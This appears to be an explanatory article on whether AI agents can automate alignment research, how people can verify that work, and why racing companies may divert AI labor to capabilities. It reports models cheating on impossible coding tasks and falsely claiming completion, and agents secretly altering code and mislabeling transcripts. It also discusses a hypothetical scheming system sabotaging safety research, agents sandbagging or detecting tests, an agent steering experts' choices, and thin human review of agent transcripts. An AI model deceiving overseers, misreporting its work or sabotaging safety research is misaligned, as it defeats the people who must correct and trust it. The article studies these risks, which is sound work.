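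The agents mostly developed variations on known methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals were to train the model on better answers that it had generated itself, an approach that builds on published work. AI judges gave the winning sycophancy method 39 out of 100 for novelty and gave the human proposals a similar score of 36.

### Work on a production model

In the main August experiment, a strong model improved much weaker ones. AI-assisted alignment requires weaker models to improve stronger ones, and Chen and colleagues tried a modest version of this. They had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores slightly higher on a general index of AI capabilities (158 versus 156). The early version had received some initial training on alignment-relevant data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

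This is direct alignment work, since the aim was to improve a particular model. Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures at once, and the researchers rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. They also rejected solutions that made the model refuse harmless requests more often or detect more often that it was being tested. To keep each attempt quick, the researchers let Sonnet 5 create training data but not invent new training methods.

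It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 reached 72 percent after the company's full alignment training.

The winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues contrast this with two published alignment pipelines for other models, Tülu 3, which used roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Llama 2-Chat, which used over 1.4 million human comparisons. The result shows that a small, well-chosen dataset can greatly improve a model's results on ten measured behaviors, but not that 2,400 examples can replace a company's alignment training, which has to cover many other behaviors. The 2,400 examples also don't include the alignment-relevant data that the early version had already received. Neither of the two published pipelines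 is Anthropic's own, which produced the 72 percent.

One weakness of the 65 percent result is that Sonnet 5 used the same type of audit to choose between solutions. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Audits can miss serious problems, too. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

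### Research questions without a score

Agents have done much worse when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so they could not look up the answers. The people who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

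One question was clearly connected to alignment. It concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and came from a paper involving researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. The other was how to detect when the data a model receives no longer matches the kind it learned to handle. Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

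The agents ran on Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic used for the ten failures. Each had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and access to GPUs and the open web. They reviewed the literature, fixed problems with their rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, with human help on only a few practical matters. The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

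Both reviewers thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested those ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them too soon. On the personas question, the agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts and found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, when they needed to redesign the study or start again. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

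The agents behaved better in one respect than in Anthropic's experiments, as Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempts to cheat. They reported negative results and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One result on the personas question also interested the reviewers. Other research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave more widely, but the agent working on this question found that training a model only on the style of such answers did not.

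The study was small, and only one of its two questions was about alignment. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, which they disclosed as a possible bias. The team repeated the data question with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw similar failures, but did not test the stronger models that came out later.

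*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested some of those models in October. It defines research taste as the ability to choose interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but its benchmark doesn't test the choice of problem. The benchmark has eight AI research tasks, including making models resist adversarial prompts. The model under test decides which experiments to run, and a separate coding agent carries them out, so weak programming doesn't affect the result much.

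The comparison with people is fairer here than in Anthropic's August experiment. At least two human experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and the same 40 hours of computing time, and they could learn from each experiment before designing the next. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human score on each task. A model that needs half as much gets a multiplier of 2.

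Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) on seven of the eight tasks, and refused the other one. The average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, which don't account for speed, have doubled only about every 14.6 months.

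Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on the same benchmark, which is statistically indistinguishable from the best human attempts. The benchmark gave it a fixed problem and a clear score. It had no such score when it wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues, and those papers were poor. The two studies differ in other ways, including the length of the work, but the contrast suggests that the lack of a score explains much of the difference in quality.

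Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the human experts had been able to see their scores.

The models showed no sign of inventing new methods. In 540 final submissions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs, every major component of every method was already in the existing literature. The same was true of the human experts' submissions. This may reflect the tasks, which people could do well by combining known techniques, more than what AI systems are able to invent.

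### The type of work with almost no evidence

The evidence that AI systems can do alignment research is strongest for empirical work where people supply the problem and a good measure of success. Agents can test many methods cheaply, and some of the methods they find also work on new benchmarks and larger models. But Cotton-Barratt, like Leike before him, notes that much the same abilities would speed up capabilities research. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could still fall behind on harder failures. Their method relies on half-hour training runs and existing benchmarks, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and new kinds of failure will have no benchmark.

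The evidence for direct alignment work is promising but narrower. Cotton-Barratt notes that developers already do a form of this work when they train models on feedback from other AI systems. The Sonnet 5 run goes further, but it is a single early trial on ten known problems.

There is almost no evidence that AI systems can do conceptual alignment research. In both Anthropic experiments, people decided what to measure. The papers that Kirgis and colleagues commissioned required some of the same judgment, and the agents failed at it. The most encouraging evidence is from the TasteVal tasks with hidden scores, where the models made their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5.0 often built its tests from public data chosen to resemble the hidden test. But those tasks had a correct score for the models to estimate, and a researcher working out how to measure whether a superintelligence is aligned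 doesn't have one.

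## Can people tell whether an AI system's alignment research is right?

People can check much of the alignment research that AI systems produce, but they are worst at checking the most important judgment, which is whether a new system is safe enough to use. Experiments and proofs can settle many smaller questions but not this one, because the direct test would be to give a possibly misaligned system real power and see what it does.

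Bowkis and colleagues base their case against automated alignment on this difficulty. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI agents to study the next. Agent 0 and the human researchers gather evidence about Agent 1, then Agent 1 helps them gather evidence about Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. Each round ends with an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the agent and uses it for the next assessment.

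This plan fails if the agents sabotage the research. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though the developer then knows it has failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that even if the agents are not scheming, the assessment could be convincing but wrong.

### The judgments that people make badly

Leike divides research tasks into crisp and fuzzy ones. A crisp task has a standard of success that experts agree on, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. Deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task, because reasonable experts can disagree about the answer. Many tasks fall in between. One way to begin is therefore to give AI systems the crisp tasks and keep the fuzzy ones for people.

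Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, although few could write down exactly how they know. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the fuzzy tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong, so asking more people does not correct the mistake. Leike's assumption that evaluating research is easier than producing it could hold for most alignment research and still fail for these tasks.

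Every safety assessment includes at least two fuzzy tasks. Researchers can't measure a powerful system's alignment directly, so they must decide what their indirect measurements show about it. They must also combine many uncertain results into one estimate. Suppose a model answers honestly in a thousand test conversations. Counting the honest answers is a crisp task, but judging how honest the model would be if it ran a company's research and could get away with lying is a fuzzy one.

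Keeping the fuzzy tasks for people is also harder than it sounds, because crisp tasks involve small judgments too. An agent that searches another model for bad behavior has to choose which behaviors to look for, how to set up the test and how to interpret what happens. Any poor choice here can make a clean result meaningless.

Researchers in other sciences have recovered from bad judgment. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, without good evidence for it. They gave it up after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. They could correct their mistake because they could keep testing their ideas at little risk. In alignment, however, a developer might discover its error only after deploying a misaligned system capable of taking control.

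### Why an AI system's errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers make undetected errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' errors to be harder to catch. This is partly because developers train these systems to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the errors that reviewers notice.

Suppose a model's research contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 80 and miss 20. If training then removes nine-tenths of the noticeable errors, the total falls to 28, but reviewers would now miss 71 percent of those that remain. They find only eight errors and may conclude that the work is almost error-free. The number of hidden errors stays at 20 in this example, but it could rise if the model learns to make weak work look strong.

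Current models already misrepresent their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests that gave models impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. People can catch many of these errors fairly easily today. The concern is that models will behave similarly on tasks where nobody knows what a correct answer looks like.

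AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a reviewer may not check for it. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they may detect a test in ways that no reviewer would notice.

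If agents produce papers much faster than people can read them, reviewers will also be under pressure to hurry. People chose the benchmarks in Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures, but agents may begin to invent the measures that other agents use to judge their work. A hidden flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that relied on it. Eventually, the arguments for a system's safety may use concepts that people can't understand.

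These are reasons to expect more undetected errors, but Bowkis and colleagues do not measure how AI systems' research compares with human research. Some evidence also points the other way, since the AI reviewer in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment caught many of the faults that human experts later found.

### When ten checks are worth only one

A developer could respond to unreliable checks by running more of them. This works well if the checks fail independently. Suppose each of ten checks has a 30 percent chance of missing a certain flaw. If they are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

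0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006,

or about six in a million. If they are perfectly correlated, they all miss it or they all catch it, so the chance that all ten miss it is still 30 percent.

Real checks fall in between. Suppose each check still has a 30 percent chance overall of missing the flaw, but there is a 5 percent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and miss it together. Otherwise, they fail independently. The chance that all ten miss the flaw is then about 5 percent, more than 8,000 times as high as if the checks were fully independent.

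The table applies these numbers to a safety assessment, assuming that before the checks researchers gave the system a 20 percent chance of having the flaw, and that the checks never raise a false alarm.

| How the ten checks fail | Chance that all ten miss a real flaw | Chance of a flaw after ten clean results |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independently | 0.0006% | 0.00015% |
| With a 5% chance of a common blind spot | 5% | 1.2% |
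| All together | 30% | 7% |

In the last row, ten clean results provide no more evidence than one. In the middle row, running a hundred checks instead of ten would hardly help, because the extra checks would have the same blind spot. A developer that assumed the checks were independent would estimate the risk at about 1.5 in a million when it was more than one in a hundred.

Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example of ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming. If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how AI agents behave, the combined evidence is much weaker than it looks. This can happen even if each paper's experiments and calculations are correct and its uncertainty is stated honestly, because the error comes from combining the papers as if they were independent.

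Copies of one AI model are prone to the same errors because they share training data and parameters. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents analyzed identical numbers differently when told the numbers were about a different subject. Their results tended to move toward what the model already believed. Some agents ran more analyses or used evidence selectively until they had support for that belief. If ten copies of such a model analyze the same safety data, their agreement may reflect their shared starting beliefs more than the data. Human reviewers with similar training can also share blind spots.

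Researchers can map which results depend on which assumptions, as some engineers already propose for safety arguments. But the map can include only dependencies that somebody has noticed, and dependencies can change suddenly. For example, many papers may assume that a model can't influence its own training, and if a new model learns to do so, they all fail at once. Relying on a few key papers would make the results easier to combine, but if an agent selects the papers, people have to trust its selection.

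### Using research that people can check to improve the checking

Carlsmith is optimistic that people can judge empirical alignment research because they have a good record of judging ordinary science, where experiments and predictions can settle disputes even when no single score measures progress. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where people can only think and argue, and disagreements tend to persist. Alignment researchers already disagree about which work in their field is any good. Carlsmith would start with empirical research and use it to improve how people check the rest.

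Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. People normally do both. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper can look for errors, but she may also know that the colleague is careful and is trying to get the right answer. Reviewers have less evidence of this kind about an AI system, so they need either better ways to check its work or better reasons to trust it.

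Automated researchers could run many experiments on how to check finished work and how far to trust the system that produced it. To improve checking, they could test methods of scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate tasks that are too difficult for people alone. A person might check a long argument one part at a time, or listen to two AI systems debate whether it contains a mistake. To learn how far to trust the system, researchers could study its internal workings and test whether good behavior on tasks that people can check carries over to tasks they can't.

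Carlsmith also expects companies to work on evaluation for commercial reasons. An AI system that deceives its reviewers or misunderstands its task is also a problem in drug research and product design, and it can slow down capabilities research. But he recognizes that AI could transform capabilities research before companies learn to automate fields such as biology, which would leave them little time to apply the lessons to alignment.

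Bowkis and colleagues see unsolved problems in both approaches. If people divide a safety assessment into parts, some parts will still be fuzzy. For instance, someone must decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a much larger one. Existing scalable oversight methods also lack a good way to combine the parts when their uncertainties are correlated. Debate, for example, was designed for arguments in which each step follows logically from the last.

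Learning from easier tasks has a different problem. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent learns to predict the wrong thing. To check whether its skill has carried over to designing tests, people would have to evaluate the new tests, which they could not do in the first place.

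Bowkis and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, that agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, chosen so that a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from the new results alone. People would have much less to read and fewer correlated results to combine. It is not yet known whether the new studies would reveal an assumption that was wrong throughout the original research.

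An AI assistant does not necessarily make people better at checking research. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce published social science findings. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams in which it took the lead, but no better than teams that worked without it. The experiment predates current models and involved social science, so it is weak evidence about how much AI systems could help alignment reviewers today.

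Carlsmith's optimism depends on how much conceptual progress is necessary before developers can build an alignment MVP. He cautiously expects that they can build one without major advances that could be tested only by argument. He agrees that somebody would still have to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the system's risk, and that this is partly conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a mistake in that step could make the whole assessment catastrophically wrong, even if every piece of evidence is sound. Better empirical research can reduce the number of judgments people have to make, but neither side thinks it can remove the need to judge what the combined evidence shows about risk.

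### Poor work on purpose

A scheming system could deliberately do poor safety research. It could withhold its best ideas, or produce research that leads its developers to trust a successor they should not, as a system called Agent-4 does in the AI 2027 scenario. It would choose errors that reviewers were likely to miss. A check that catches 70 percent of accidental errors might catch far fewer of these, so the check's past record would be a poor guide to its reliability.

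Some experimental evidence suggests that models can behave this way. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, AI agents secretly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that standard alignment tests have recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Their report comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior.

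Carlsmith replies that the first automated alignment researchers would not have to be superintelligent. People would need to detect sabotage by a system about as good as the best human experts, which is hard but much easier than detecting it in a far more capable system. Much of the research on preventing scheming is also empirical, so it could be among the first work to automate. But a scheming system could distort the evidence about whether it is scheming by behaving well during those experiments.

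The possibility of sabotage matters most when people stop checking the AI's work. In his 2025 post *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer proposed two conditions for doing so. The AI agents must be at least as capable of safety research as the people they replace, and developers must have good reason to trust the agents to keep doing it properly without close supervision. A developer that met both conditions could hand over the work before solving the whole alignment problem, because it would only need successors at least as capable and trustworthy as its own staff.

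Both conditions again raise the difficulty of judging fuzzy tasks. To know that agents are as good as people at alignment research, someone must compare their work on questions that experts dispute. To know that the agents will remain trustworthy, someone must predict how they will behave in situations no test has covered. Carlsmith's alignment MVP requires less, since people would keep checking its work. Those checks protect the developer only if people can still reach their own conclusions and have time to do so.

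### Whether experts keep their own judgment

Experts who work with an AI agent may adopt its judgments without realizing it. Anthropic researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude Code to evaluate a fictional advisory program for farms and recommend whether to expand it. All had experience in causal inference, using data to work out what causes what.

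The analysts had to make four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. One was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. The researchers secretly flipped a coin to decide which option each agent would favor. The agent then argued for that option, but it was not allowed to misrepresent the data and had to change its position if the evidence went against it.

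Analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent the researchers would have expected if the agents had no influence. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives a range from 81 percent, for the choice of which farms to include, to 92 percent, for the measure of productivity. Analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's argument changed their minds 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent of the time when it agreed.

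Afterward, 77 percent of participants used at least one of the agent's arguments to explain their choices, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent said where the argument came from. About half thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, but the agents had influenced them about as much as they had influenced the rest.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent favored expanding the program, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it did not. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was not statistically significant in the study's main analysis (one-sided p = 0.069). By this stage, analysts had numerical results and a fixed threshold for success, so they had less room for judgment. The agent's earlier influence could still have affected those results.

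This was one task, and the researchers deliberately gave the agents stronger preferences than they would normally have. Both options were defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent was not making a mistake. Agents may even have helped. Of the 50 analysts who used one, 3 made serious errors, compared with 6 of the 11 who chose to work without one. But those 11 had less experience on average, so the two groups are not comparable.

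The study is more worrying as evidence that AI agents could lead different teams to make the same choice. Suppose five research teams work separately, with agents that all favor the same one of two methods. If each team follows its agent 86 percent of the time, there is a 47 percent chance that all five will choose that method, compared with 3 percent if they tossed coins. Outsiders could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. UA.News' *Analysts chose AI's position in 86% of cases* reports that the study's researchers see AI safety as a field where such influence could matter.

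More expertise may not solve the problem. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled got worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid. Reviewers might do better if they wrote down their own opinion before seeing the agent's, but in the Anthropic study many analysts who had already stated a preference still gave it up.

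### How much people check now

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01 percent of what AI agents do inside leading AI companies. They derived this figure from the companies' own reports, and it combines two very different estimates.

Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week in total. People review about 50 of them, or between one in a million and one in two million (0.0001 to 0.00005 percent). This estimate covers only the company's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that human reviewers received between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 records of coding agents' work (0.01 to 0.001 percent). OpenAI's share is therefore 10 to 200 times Anthropic's, so "less than 0.01 percent" doesn't convey how low Anthropic's share is.

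These figures cover only the safety staff who look for dangerous behavior in the records that AI monitors select, not the employees who read an agent's code or discuss its results as part of their ordinary work. The figures therefore don't mean that nobody reads 99.99 percent of AI-generated alignment research. But ordinary reading has weaknesses too. Pistillo and colleagues quote a company's admission that its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

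It is also unclear how good the dedicated reviewers are. Anthropic did not extensively test its human review or the AI summaries that its reviewers read, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If a serious incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers would need almost two years to check them at 50 a week, though they could presumably work faster in an emergency.

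Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing the whole system by planting flaws in agents' work and counting how many get past both monitors and people. Airport security similarly projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. For alignment research, Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team try to find them with AI help. Such a test could also show whether different reviewers tend to miss the same errors, and how strong that correlation is. It could not measure how often reviewers miss kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

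Human review will probably become harder to justify as AI speeds up everything around it. Suppose a study takes eight days of work and two days of human review. Skipping the review saves a fifth of the time. If AI cuts the eight days to half a day, skipping the same review saves four-fifths. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, though only some of that wait is for review. They argue that competition will push companies to have AI systems do the review too, especially if companies believe an early lead could become permanent.

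People at AI companies still make the most important decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, they set the general direction of research and decide whether to release a model. Anthropic is considering whether to require people to review and approve certain decisions as its agents take on more research, but it has not said which ones.

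## Why would a developer in a race give its AI labor to capabilities?

A company that could assign all its AI agents to alignment may have strong reasons not to. The best-known version of this argument is Michael Dickens's *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment research?* (2025). Dickens calls the plan to have AI systems do alignment research "alignment bootstrapping" and says it is central to proposals from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several individual safety researchers.

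Dickens points out that only a small minority of the human researchers at AI companies work on alignment. If it will make sense to put most human-level AI systems on alignment, it should make sense to put most human researchers on it now. Companies don't do this, so he expects them to use nearly all their AI researchers to speed up capabilities too. Cheaper labor doesn't change the incentive, because when the leading company reaches human-level AI, its closest rival will be a few months behind at most, and the leader will again say that it can't risk stopping.

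A company could answer that today's systems are far from dangerous and that it will change its priorities when the danger is near. Dickens grants that an ideally altruistic company might do that, but he sees little reason to expect it from real ones. A company that intends to put safety first later could demonstrate that intention by putting safety first now.

How companies have assigned human researchers is good but imperfect evidence of how they will assign AI agents. Alignment researchers may be a small share of staff partly because experienced ones are scarce, whereas a company could reassign thousands of AI agents in an afternoon. This also makes it easier to move agents off safety, especially since an AI agent will probably work on whatever its owner assigns, while a human safety researcher may refuse a transfer to capabilities. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*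 (2025), AI companies have no detailed plans for their automated researchers that outsiders could audit.

### Private gain and shared risk

A company might choose capabilities even if its managers take the danger seriously. Suppose three companies are each worth $100 billion to their owners if there is no catastrophe, and nothing if there is one. One company could move some of its AI agents from capabilities to alignment, which would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. That reduction would be worth $1 billion to each company. But the company that moved its agents would fall behind and lose $2 billion of expected business to the other two. It would end up $1 billion worse off, so it keeps the agents on capabilities.

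The three companies together would have gained $3 billion, because any business one of them loses only moves to the others. Everyone else would also have been safer, but that benefit doesn't appear in any company's accounts.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, builds a formal model of the same two forces. Each company counts only its own part of the harm its speed may cause, and each can win business by arriving before the others. Gan asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a company accepts it. If a common rule slows all the companies together, the required reduction is just r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. For one of N companies in a race, it is

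N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies, r = 0.25 percent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing company accepts another month only if it cuts the total hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. (Total hazard is the monthly risk added up over the takeoff.) Under a common rule, 0.25 points is enough. Of the 8 points between these two figures, 7.5 come from the contest for the market and only 0.5 from ignoring harm to the other companies.

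Those proportions largely follow from Gan's assumptions. He chose κ so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capabilities research, and he took the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The model does show that, under those assumptions, impatience and indifference to others' losses would not on their own make companies race that fast. Because it fixes safety at 5 percent of compute, the model explains a company's speed better than its choice between safety and capabilities.

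*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, more goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, to leave it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

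Cheap AI labor increases every firm's resources, which in this model always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, the extra resources can also lower the risk, because each firm can put more into safety, but above the critical number of firms they raise it.

A larger danger to the company itself would change the calculation. In the invented example, if moving the agents cut the risk by three points instead of one, the company would gain $3 billion and lose $2 billion, so it would move them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar argument about countries in *Against racing to AGI*. They argue that supporters of racing underestimate the catastrophic risk to the winner and may overestimate the prize. Those supporters treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum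 concede that racing might still make sense against an opponent certain to race, but they think opponents' choices can be influenced. Their argument gives companies a selfish reason to be careful, but only if managers believe the risk is that large.

### Whether a constant share is enough

One commenter on Dickens's post replied that alignment bootstrapping may not require companies to change their priorities. Suppose a company gives alignment 5 percent of its resources today and still gives it 5 percent when it has human-level AI. Its alignment workforce then becomes much more powerful just as the problem becomes harder. AI makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, but it may speed up alignment by a similar factor, so automation need not leave safety further behind.

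This is a good answer to the claim that a small share must fail, but it doesn't show that 5 percent is enough. With equal speedups, 5 percent of labor is enough only if the safety work is at most a nineteenth (5/95) as large as the capabilities work. The commenter agreed that success depends on the relative difficulty of the two. As a reason for hope, he suggested that researchers might find an alignment method that keeps working as systems improve. Alignment researchers would then be largely finished, while capabilities researchers would have to keep finding better algorithms.

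The reply also assumes that alignment research gets faster as AI becomes more capable. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a position paper from the machine learning conference ICML, disputes this, citing structural barriers to automating the field. Human review is one plausible barrier. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* estimates that if automation made AI development 30 times as fast, people might need to do at least 30 times as much review and oversight. AI systems could take over some of that work, but the number of human safety workers wouldn't grow thirtyfold.

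If 5 percent is too little for safety, a company can take the extra compute from serving customers instead of from capabilities research. Gan (2026) models this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, starting with 50 percent of compute on capabilities, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on customers. Raising safety to about 15 percent by taking compute from customers lowers the modeled chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent without delaying any capability. If the company does more of the safety work early in the takeoff, the chance falls to 51 percent with the same reduction in compute for customers.

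The best such schedule in Gan's model starts with more than a third of compute on safety and returns to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability. A developer that promises to race first and attend to safety later would be doing the reverse. Early safety work is valuable because it protects against everything that follows, but this assumes that lessons from weaker systems still apply to stronger ones. The model also has a regulator choose the schedule, whereas a company deciding for itself would have to give up some of the business that pays for its place in the race.

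### Whether cheap labor helps safety more

The same commenter suggested that AI labor might help safety research more than capabilities research, even if companies don't favor safety, because safety research depends more on labor and less on compute. Some alignment work is pure theory and needs almost no compute, whereas capabilities are harder to improve by theory alone.

A simple illustration shows how large this advantage could be. Let C be compute and L be labor, and suppose that

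- capability progress is proportional to C^0.5 × L^0.5;
- safety progress is proportional to C^0.2 × L^0.8.

The exponents are assumptions that express the commenter's claim, not measurements. If labor increases tenfold while compute and the share of each that goes to safety stay the same, capability progress becomes 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times as fast and safety progress 10^0.8 ≈ 6.3 times as fast. Safety's speedup is about twice as large, even though developers haven't shifted any resources toward it.

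The company can easily cancel this advantage. If safety's share of labor falls from 5 percent to about 2.1 percent, both kinds of research speed up by the same factor. If its share of compute falls in step with its share of labor, the advantage disappears at about 2.6 percent. This could happen without any cuts, because safety would still have more than four times as much labor as before, and managers could truthfully say they had greatly expanded it.

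The size of the advantage depends on how easily labor can replace compute in capabilities research, and the best available estimates conflict. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek over various years from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how much more compute each company used per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If σ is above 1, extra labor can largely make up for a shortage of compute, and if it is 0, extra labor is useless without more compute.

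Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58. When they assumed that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, which become more expensive as those models grow, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The table below applies these results to the illustration, assuming that labor and compute currently matter equally for capabilities. In every row, ten times the labor makes safety progress 6.3 times as fast.

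| σ in capabilities research | Capability progress with ten times the labor | Safety's share of labor at which its advantage disappears |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 (labor can't replace compute) | 1.0 times | 0.5% |
| 1 (the illustration above) | 3.2 times | 2.1% |
| 2.58 (labor replaces compute easily) | 4.6 times | 3.4% |

In the first row, a company gains nothing by diverting AI labor to capabilities, while in the last it gains a lot and safety's advantage is small. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which estimate is right. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024.

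Researchers' accounts support the view that compute limits capabilities research. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so abundant labor wouldn't produce enormous speedups. But a compute limit could still allow a large speedup. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* includes an example in which labor can only partly replace compute, and progress with unlimited labor levels off at about 30 times today's pace, or a year's worth of progress in about 12 days.

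There is no comparable estimate for safety research. The agents in Anthropic's experiment on ten alignment failures trained each small model for half an hour on one chip, which suggests that some useful safety work takes little compute. Other safety work takes much more. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of models, thought that finding every feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would take far more compute than training the model took.

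Capabilities research also varies in how much it depends on labor rather than compute. On a 10-point scale of dependence on labor, the forum post *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* rates agent scaffolding at 6.62, almost the same as scalable oversight at 6.75, but pre-training algorithms at only 2.12. A company with more AI researchers than its compute can support could therefore move the extra ones from pre-training to scaffolding before it considered moving them to safety.

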